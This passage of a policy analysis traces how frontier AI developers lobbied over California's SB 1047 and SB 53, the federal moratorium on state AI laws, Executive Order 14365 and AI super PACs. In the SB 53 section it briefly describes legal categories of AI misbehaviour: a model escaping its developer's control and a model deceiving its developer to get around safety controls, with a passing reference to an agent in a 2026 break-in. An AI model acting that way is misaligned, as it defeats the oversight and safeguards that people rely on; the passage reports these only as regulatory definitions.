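In its second letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed. Judging by the table, that is about right. Amodei, who signed the letter, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. He thought companies like his could probably manage the burden of complying, given the importance of preventing catastrophic misuse.

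He saw three main benefits. Developers would have to adopt plans and be honest about them, liability would give them a reason to make the plans work, and the prospect of liability would push them to invest in the science of reducing risk. In explaining the first, he undercut any argument for relying on voluntary frameworks by admitting that some companies still had no plan, that others had been vague, and that "nothing prevents companies from making misleading statements" about their plans or test results. Later in the letter, he wrote that the public and lawmakers could not verify whether companies followed their plans.

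"Nothing" slightly overstates the law, because federal and state consumer protection agencies can act against deception. But they would struggle to prove that a company had lied about tests that only its own staff had seen. Amodei's admission applied equally to Anthropic and its competitors.

Amodei's remaining concerns were mostly about pre-harm enforcement. The state agency's rules for auditors were binding, although its guidance on safety plans was not, so developers might feel they had to run any test the agency told auditors to look for. As far as Amodei understood, this would not cause unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred. Calvin points out that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so the state could not have used them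 casually. Anthropic repeated its July objections to the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

Amodei thought detailed standards might become appropriate in as little as two to three years, once the industry knew more about what worked, but he also thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three. On those estimates, dangerous models could arrive before the standards for handling them. Amodei recognized this dilemma and called for rules that could adapt quickly, such as one that requires a safety process without prescribing its contents.

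Amodei agreed with OpenAI that, in theory, the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks. But he doubted that Congress would act in time, and he thought California could draw on the AI Safety Institute's guidance.

### Whether Anthropic endorsed the bill

Anthropic's July letter to the committee had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in capitals at the top. The subject line of its August letter to Newsom gives only the bill's number and Wiener's name, though letters to a California governor about a bill normally state a position there. Amodei does not ask Newsom to sign the bill anywhere in the letter. He advises on how to implement it if it becomes law, then sets out principles for regulation "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". When Anthropic (2025) backed California's next safety bill, SB 53, it used the word "endorsing" in the headline of its announcement.

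Many people nevertheless took the August letter as support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* is one example. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, by anonymous backers of the bill, says that Anthropic hesitated but ultimately came out in support. Another account from the bill's supporters, *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, more carefully reports that Anthropic considered the bill "good on balance", and mentions this separately from the unions, artists and nonprofits it lists as supporters.

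Anthropic's letter to the governor seems best described as a favorable opinion rather than an endorsement. This did not break the company's July promise, because it had committed to supporting the bill only if legislators made all of its changes. The letter probably still helped the bill's supporters, because on the same day that OpenAI warned the bill would drive companies out of California, Anthropic, also a frontier developer, told the governor that it could comply.

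### The dispute over Anthropic's role

Critics accused Anthropic of weakening the bill, and the August amendments dismayed several people who wanted strong regulation. Mowshowitz collected their reactions. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, complained that the state could now use the bill "only after something really bad happens". Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at Oxford, wrote that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Both overstated the change, since the state could still seek court orders, as well as penalties for an imminent threat.

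They were right about its general direction, though. Much safety law punishes dangerous conduct even when nobody gets hurt. Police can arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, and it would be odd to make them wait for a crash. Anthropic answered that everyone knows drunk driving is dangerous, whereas nobody yet knew which AI safeguards worked. That is a reason for caution about detailed standards, but a much weaker reason to spare a company that ignores a danger its own tests have revealed. In July, however, Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act if such a company broke its own plan.

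David Manheim, a risk researcher, thought the amended bill was unlikely to materially reduce the risk from dangerous models. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the latest changes but still considered the bill an improvement, especially because of its whistleblower protections, which remained in the bill despite Anthropic's attempt to narrow them.

Anthropic was only partly responsible for the amendments. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) attributes them to "Anthropic and others", and Calvin says that start-ups and larger companies had also objected to the pricing rules. The clause on the quality of safety plans follows Anthropic's letter closely and is the best evidence of the company's influence.

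Anthropic asked for the identity checks to be removed, which its investors would also have wanted. Amazon and Alphabet, which Campus Technology names as backers of Anthropic, both rent out computing power on a vast scale, so the checks would have burdened them more than Anthropic. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety, and that may well have been its real reason.

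The second complaint was that Anthropic got most of what it asked for and then held back its support. After the amendments, Mowshowitz argued that the company should support the bill publicly because legislators had made the most important changes and expecting more was unrealistic. He noted that Anthropic could always cite an unmet request as a reason not to. An all-or-nothing condition with more than a dozen parts makes this easy. It also gives legislators less reason to bargain with the company next time, because they may concede a lot and get little public support in return. Some critics go further and accuse Anthropic of trying to kill the bill in private, which its published letters can neither confirm nor rule out.

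Anthropic's defenders can argue that a weaker law is better than a stronger bill that fails. In July, Anthropic had argued that much of the opposition came from provisions unrelated or only loosely related to catastrophic risk, and that removing them would broaden support. There is some evidence for this. Samuel Hammond, who had thought the earlier bill went too far, called the amended version "very reasonable", and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes addressed his main concerns. Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047* considered the amended bill less ambitious but probably better overall.

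The amendments had less effect on the most powerful opponents. Zoe Lofgren acknowledged the improvements but still opposed the bill, and OpenAI announced its opposition six days after the committee vote. Newsom's main objection was that the bill ignored smaller models. Anthropic's proposals would not have addressed this, because the company wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for coverage, not lower it.

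The changes probably made the bill easier to comply with. Training a model can take months, and a developer cannot describe every test in advance, so it makes sense to require the details before release instead. Companies are also more likely to take a law seriously if they can realistically follow it, and courts can enforce such a law more easily.

Mowshowitz thought the amended bill was more likely to pass and had a better ratio of benefits to costs, but would do less good than the earlier version if both became law. Whether the amendments were worthwhile depends on how much they improved the bill's chances. If the original would have done 100 units of good and had a 30% chance of becoming law, its expected value was 30. An amended bill worth 70 units would need a chance above about 43% to beat it. Nobody knows the real figures, and the veto doesn't show that amending the bill was a mistake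 or the right choice, since Newsom might have vetoed the original too. But the same reasoning counts against Anthropic's decision not to endorse the final bill. Once the company believed that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, it had reason to do what it could to get the bill signed, and clearly asking the governor to sign would have had little downside.

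## The push to bar state AI laws and the money behind it

In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025, which ended the duty to share safety test results. The White House science office then asked for comments on a new AI Action Plan, and the companies sent in their proposals that March.

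### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compares the submissions and reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Amazon complained about a "growing patchwork" but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

The trade association TechNet (2025) proposed a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development until the country had national standards. Obsolete lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic among TechNet's members. Anthropic therefore belonged to a group that was asking for a moratorium shortly before Anthropic itself lobbied against one, although TechNet's version was much narrower than the one Congress later considered.

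| Company or group | Request on state laws | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state rules on frontier model security for companies that join a federal partnership | A "purely voluntary" partnership for testing and sharing information |
| Google | Preemption of state laws that affect frontier models | A national framework focused on national security |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | No export controls on open models |
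| Andreessen Horowitz | Preemption of state restrictions on developing models | A federal law to that effect |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models | National standards, which would end the moratorium |
| Anthropic | None | More government testing, which could become mandatory if evidence showed critical risks |

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google called preemption "properly a federal prerogative". It suggested that the government work with industry on protocols for finding national security risks in frontier models. It also argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. This position is compatible with Google DeepMind's safety framework, because a company can take precautions against misuse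 without accepting liability for it. Without that liability, however, the framework would have remained the main check on how carefully Google took those precautions.

Meta devoted most of its submission to defending open models. It had recently published its own safety framework, but Platformer found that the word "safety" did not appear in the submission.

Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the testing agreements it had signed with developers. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It wrote that if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems for these risks". This left room for a binding rule but asked for less than Anthropic had in California, where it wanted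 the law to require safety plans immediately. Anthropic seems to have adjusted its request to suit an administration that disliked regulation.

### OpenAI's proposed exchange

Under the heading "Preemption", OpenAI (2025) proposed a partnership between the federal government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would oversee it, perhaps by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute. Companies could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and would have a single point of contact in the federal government. They would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and could test models at secure federal sites. The government would also evaluate foreign models and coordinate technical standards for frontier safeguards.

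Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules "that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI's example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier, so OpenAI was presumably worried about similar bills.

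OpenAI openly described the arrangement as an exchange in which the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That figure overstates the burden because most bills fail. States considered about 600 AI bills in 2024 and enacted about 100 (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). No state had yet enacted a law like SB 1047.

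Of all the frontier developers' proposals up to that point, this one comes closest to substituting voluntary commitments for law. In August 2024, Jason Kwon had argued about which level of government should make the rules. Less than seven months later, OpenAI wanted states to have no say over the frontier security of participating companies, and the federal arrangement it offered instead was voluntary. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the top AI companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden, so the public would have given up state laws largely in return for testing it had already been promised.

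The proposal also resembles deemed compliance, since a company would be exempt from state law if it joined a federal scheme. But OpenAI did not say what a company would have to do to keep its exemption, or what would happen if a test showed a model was dangerous. SB 1047 would have barred the release of such a model.

OpenAI mainly argued that state laws could slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on, because the laws are easier to enforce against American companies. This argument has some merit, since California would struggle to collect a penalty from a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download. But the burden on OpenAI would depend on the particular law, and as the comparison with SB 1047 showed, OpenAI had already promised to do much of what that bill required. OpenAI did not argue that its own safety work made state law unnecessary, and it did not mention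 its Preparedness Framework in this part of the submission.

In a footnote, OpenAI added that preempting state laws "will require an act of Congress".

### The ten-year moratorium

Obsolete traces the idea of a moratorium to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that Google and Amazon partly fund. In May 2024, he proposed a "learning period" without state AI laws. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing". He later became a leading House supporter of a provision that would have preempted state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

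The House passed the provision on May 22, 2025, by a single vote, as part of President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It would have barred states from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now*. Hung (2026) points out that it would have blocked all such laws, not only those that conflicted with federal law. This difference was large because there was hardly any federal AI law for state laws to conflict with.

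The proposed ban on state AI laws also covered far more than frontier models. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that it would override more than 200 state laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties warned that these included laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, automated phone scams and software that sets discriminatory rents. A ban limited to frontier safety laws would have had far fewer opponents.

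In the Senate, the package could pass with a simple majority only if its contents affected the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for broadband. A state could refuse the money and keep its AI laws, but if it accepted any, it had to comply with the moratorium or risk losing its share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund as well. This put the most pressure on poor rural states. Obsolete calculates that Montana's share of the fund equaled 22% of its state budget, while New York's equaled 0.3%.

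### Who lobbied for it

A lobbyist acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium, according to a Financial Times report cited by Obsolete. American Edge, a group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium. OpenAI was less direct. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, endorsed preemption on LinkedIn, and Sam Altman said in an interview that he still thought some regulation was necessary but that a patchwork of state laws "would probably be a real mess".

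An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the provision came from Andreessen Horowitz, not the largest companies. The lobbyist said those companies "all wanted it" but worried that asking for it directly would look greedy. This is a single anonymous account, but it is consistent with the March submissions, in which none of the large developers asked for a ban on every kind of state AI law with nothing to replace it. The companies' federal lobbying reports cannot confirm or refute the account.

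Supporting the moratorium was harder to reconcile with the companies' earlier promises than opposing SB 1047 had been. Kwon could say that he wanted federal regulation instead of SB 1047, but the moratorium included no federal regulation. It would have left the White House commitments as the main safeguard for much longer than anyone had suggested in 2023, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed them as a stopgap.

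### Anthropic's campaign against it

Albergotti reported in May, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress to vote against the provision. The lobbying angered White House officials, who complained at a meeting about it and about the former Biden officials Anthropic had hired. Anthropic was trying to win government business at the time, so opposing the administration carried a commercial risk.

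In June, Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times that he understood the worry about inconsistent state laws, but that a ten-year moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that could change the world within two years. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* describes his alternative, a federal transparency standard. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, explain how they planned to reduce the risks, and disclose what they had done to make a model safe before releasing it. In the meantime, states could pass similar narrow laws, which the federal standard could then supersede.

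Anthropic also accepted preemption, provided that Congress passed a federal rule first. Its proposal would have codified what Anthropic already did voluntarily, requiring every major developer to publish its policy and test results. But it was more modest than the testing and auditing regimes Amodei had hoped for at Bletchley Park. The standard he described in 2025 would have required companies to disclose what they were doing and left Congress to decide later whether that was good enough.

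Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* accused Amodei of trying to use regulation to protect Anthropic from competition. His proposals do not fit that charge very well. In July, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out a fuller version of the standard, which would have applied only to the largest developers and so would not have burdened start-ups. It might still have given Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size, such as xAI and Meta, which had put less work into their frameworks.

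### The Senate vote

In the last days before the vote, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection released by the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, quotes critics who replied that laws written to control AI burden it by design. Companies could therefore have challenged almost any of them in court.

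Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates how firm the opposition had been, because at least one of the compromise's two sponsors must have voted to delete it. The Senate clearly rejected this moratorium, but most of the objections concerned children, consumers and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence that senators wanted states to regulate frontier models.

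By August, the industry was trying again, with OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Republicans then tried to add a similar moratorium to the annual defense bill. Congress left it out, as Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) recounts.

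### The case for a single national rule

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, shared Kwon's worry about a patchwork of state laws. He told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress the job of regulating interstate commerce. Some Democrats agreed. In testimony to a House hearing called *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer quoted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had endorsed a moratorium and wanted Congress to preempt his own state's AI law because of its "complex compliance regime".

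In testimony to the same hearing, Frazier based his case for federal control on threats to national security and economic stability. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and the weapons experts, and a failure in one state could hurt people in every state. This is a strong argument for federal control of frontier models, but a much weaker one for overriding a state law on deepfakes or rents.

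The claim that state AI laws conflict is weaker than it sounds. Two laws conflict in the strict sense only if obeying one means breaking the other. When Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for examples, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions would add legal work, but a company can comply with several at once by following the broadest. A Colorado law that requires companies to keep hiring data appears to conflict with a California law that lets people have their data deleted, but the California law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

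The frontier safety bills were also becoming more alike. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) compared proposals from California, New York and Michigan in July 2025 and found that all three would require developers to publish safety protocols. California's bill at that stage gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York's gave them 72 hours, so a company that reported every incident within 72 hours would have met both deadlines.

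If companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, legislators in California or New York are in effect making policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote them out. That seems to be the best argument for a national rule, and it holds even if state laws don't conflict. But it doesn't justify blocking state laws before Congress has passed a national standard.

Without a federal standard, preemption would have left little besides the voluntary frameworks. If a developer had dropped its tests for biological weapons risks and announced the change honestly, neither a state nor the Federal Trade Commission could have required it to resume the tests.

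Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, doubted that companies would let Congress write a good law. He recalled that the industry had also complained about a patchwork of state laws when California passed a data privacy law in 2018, and six years later Congress had still not passed a national one. Supporters of a moratorium could argue that it would give Congress time to write a good law, but it would also remove much of the companies' reason to want a federal law, which is to avoid a patchwork.

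### Executive Order 14365

By November 19, 2025, while Congress was still considering the defense bill, the White House had drafted an executive order on state AI laws. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, published the text. The draft singled out California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September, as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. It also blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

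Trump signed the final version on December 11. White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) leaves out both passages and names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. The order has five main parts:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
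- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with laws on that list lose access to some of the remaining broadband money, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful answers.
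- White House advisers must draft a law to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

SB 53 is still an obvious target because it is mainly a disclosure law and two of these measures are about disclosure. The draft law must leave in place state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Frontier safety is not on that list, but the advisers can add other subjects.

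A company can object on First Amendment grounds to a law requiring it to publish its safety plan, even if it already publishes one voluntarily. If courts accepted the objection, companies would be free to stop publishing their frameworks.

The order's lawsuits, funding conditions and agency rules all take time and may fail. National Law Review's *OpenAI's Footnote Problem* (2025) noted that OpenAI's footnote about needing an act of Congress could be awkward for the administration's lawyers. The argument about interstate commerce came partly from industry. Transformer noted that the draft closely followed an argument Andreessen Horowitz published in September that the Constitution stops states from excessively burdening interstate commerce even where Congress has not acted.

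The developers responded differently to the order. Anthropic continued to support state laws. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and, early that year, a bill in Illinois. Before the order, Amodei (2025) had said in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company preferred a federal standard but could not wait for Congress. By September 2026, OpenAI had asked for mandatory federal rules and had also asked California to strengthen a state law it once fought, according to Stan (2026) in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. Lehane called the industry's turn to the states "reverse federalism".

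### The super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, received its first big donations in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote. It aims to elect members of Congress who favor a single national framework for AI. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Congress later passed a digital currency law that the industry wanted. Like Fairshake, Leading the Future has separate arms for the two parties, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

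Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which compiles federal filings, puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million as of November 2026. NOTUS (2026) reported a higher figure from the group itself, which said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone. That total included nonprofit groups with undisclosed donors, so outsiders cannot check it. The filings are the better guide to what the super PACs had, but they probably understate what the whole operation could spend.

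About $75 million of the disclosed money, or 93%, came from two sources. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The other $50 million came from Andreessen Horowitz. Citation Needed lists it as four gifts in the names of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, but NOTUS names the firm as the donor.

The Brockmans gave their $25 million in their own names, and the gifts do not prove that OpenAI's management or board approved. Reports often blur this difference between executives' money and their company's. Citation Needed counts the $25 million under OpenAI in its list of related companies, and Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) called the super PAC's funds "OpenAI money" and its winning candidates "pro-OpenAI lawmakers". The gifts are still relevant to OpenAI's record because one of its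 most senior executives was paying to promote the policy that the company had requested in March 2025, with a sum that an employee who disagreed could hardly have matched.

*Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount* reports that Meta set up its own super PAC while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, said the group would support state candidates "who embrace AI development". If Meta helps elect state legislators who share its views, it has less need for Congress to override state laws. Because Meta used company money for the super PAC and also supports American Edge, its political spending is easier to attribute to the company than Brockman's gifts are to OpenAI.

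Anthropic also used company money, but it funded the other side. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. The gift is consistent with Anthropic's public position, but it gives critics the same reason to be suspicious as Meta's spending does, because Anthropic was helping to choose the legislators who would regulate it. The gift was smaller than the Brockmans' combined donation, but the company itself decided to make it.

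### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. According to Citation Needed, Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him, which was 22% of the $37.3 million its network spent on 50 races. The network spent the rest supporting candidates.

Bores had rich supporters too. Guardrails Alliance (2026), which tracks the super PACs, found in filings through May that AI-aligned groups had spent $4.16 million supporting him and $2.86 million opposing him. Well over half of Think Big's spending therefore came in the last weeks before the June 23 primary. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

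Bores's loss does not show that the money decided the race, since candidates lose primaries for many reasons. The campaign also made him and his law far better known. But legislators considering similar bills in other states will have noticed what happened to him, so super PACs can discourage legislation even if their advertisements change few votes. However, Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races by that summer and lost only Bores's.

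Leading the Future's results elsewhere were mixed. In March, three Republicans it supported won primaries in Texas and North Carolina, all in safe seats. Brown (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries two weeks later. Think Big spent $1.4 million there on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. In July the super PAC still had $31 million for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

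### The November 2026 elections

AI companies and executives also gave directly to candidates, in much smaller amounts. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists 20 candidates who received such donations in races where the AI super PACs did not spend. Eleven of them won in November and three lost. Four had lost their primaries, one chose not to run, and the Alaska Senate race was still undecided when the list was last updated.

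The winners included the leaders of both parties in the House, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who each received just over $100,000. In North Carolina's Senate race, industry donors gave $99,500 to Roy Cooper, the Democrat who won, and $37,000 to his Republican opponent, Michael Whatley. Donors who give to both candidates in a race are probably paying for access to whoever wins. Most of the 11 winners also held safe seats or were clear favorites, so their victories are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. The donations may matter more in the new Congress, which can take up preemption again after the federal bills of 2026.

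## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: company frameworks become legal duties

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier AI. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Scott Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as the first state bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53.

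### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies this covers, because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the threshold in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count is probably too low, since Anthropic described itself as one of the developers the bill would govern.

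The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

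A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, protection of unreleased model weights, use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

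Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face unless its agent had deceived OpenAI in this way.

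The whistleblower rules bar developers from punishing or silencing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They protect only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, although California's general whistleblower law covers other employees. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

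Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. SB 1047's penalties could have been many times larger, but the main ones required actual harm or an imminent threat, which SB 53's do not.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Suppose a large developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to delay release if a model scores too high. Before SB 53, the company could have skipped the test without breaking any law written for AI. A consumer protection agency might have sued, but would have had to show that the company misled consumers.

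If a company skips a test required by its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53 for that failure alone. Claiming to have run the test is a separate violation, unless the company made the claim reasonably and in good faith. The law protects a safety team member who reports the missing test to the attorney general. The company also cannot avoid these obligations by having no framework, as some signatories of the Seoul commitments did.

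A developer can still change its framework. The law gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, which the attorney general has no power to reject. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter on this point, because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it. The law doesn't require such a clause, but a company that keeps one in its framework has to obey it.

The company also chooses its own thresholds. One developer might delay a release if its model could help a biology student make a weapon, while another might do so only if the model could design a new pathogen by itself, and both would comply. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Siméon Campos's objection to unquantified risk therefore applies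 to the law as much as to the frameworks.

The laws also give companies more reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because a developer that promises more now takes on more legal risk. A framework that lists procedures the company "may utilize", as xAI's did in August 2025, is hard to violate. However, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that courts could use published frameworks to decide what reasonable care means in the industry. A company with an unusually weak framework might then do badly in a lawsuit after an accident.

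The attorney general also has to learn that a company has broken its promise before acting on it. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Transformer concluded that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify", since it would depend almost entirely on insiders coming forward.

### OpenAI's request to count other agreements as compliance

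In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to exempt companies from state frontier safety laws if they joined a voluntary federal partnership. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, OpenAI took a similar idea to California. PYMNTS called this a turnaround in strategy, because the company was now looking to a state for common rules.

*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), an August 11 letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to consider frontier developers "compliant with its state requirements" if they either signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53, which was then before the legislature. OpenAI would have qualified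 at once, because it had just announced that it would sign the Code and already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute.

Lehane accepted that California might have requirements and asked the state to treat companies as having met them by other means. Strictly, this was a request for deemed compliance rather than a substitution argument, since he did not claim that requirements were unnecessary because companies already behaved responsibly.

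The practical effect depends on which of the two routes a company took. A company that signed the Code remains subject to the AI Act, and a European regulator can fine it. But it gives its safety framework and risk reports to that regulator, while SB 53 requires companies to publish their disclosures. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, makes this comparison and concedes that California's disclosures are less detailed. Under Lehane's proposal, Californians would have depended on a foreign agency to enforce rules written for the European market.

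The federal route was much weaker. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and the agency cannot fine a developer or block a release. Lehane also made the exemption depend on signing an agreement, not on keeping its terms. If a company had signed one and then released a dangerous model in violation of its own published framework, California could not have penalized it, because it would have counted as compliant. For companies that took this route, the result would have been almost the same as having no state law.

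As written, the request covered all of California's requirements for frontier developers. It would have let companies avoid the enforceable framework, incident reports to the state, and the audits that were still in the bill then. It could also have removed whistleblower protections, although Lehane did not mention them.

Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies could carry out tests "that a state simply cannot do", because they have national security expertise and access to sensitive information. That is true of some tests for weapons risks, but SB 53 did not require the state to test models or prevent companies from working with CAISI. He also warned that Chinese companies would ignore state laws, and that California might create an AI version of its Environmental Quality Act, a law often blamed for making housing hard to build. The comparison is poor because SB 53 required large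 companies to publish and follow their own plans.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as a supporter of federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that the company really wanted fewer bills, according to Transformer. His point about the missing principles was fair in 2025, but OpenAI asked for mandatory federal rules a year later, which makes his guess about its motive harder to confirm.

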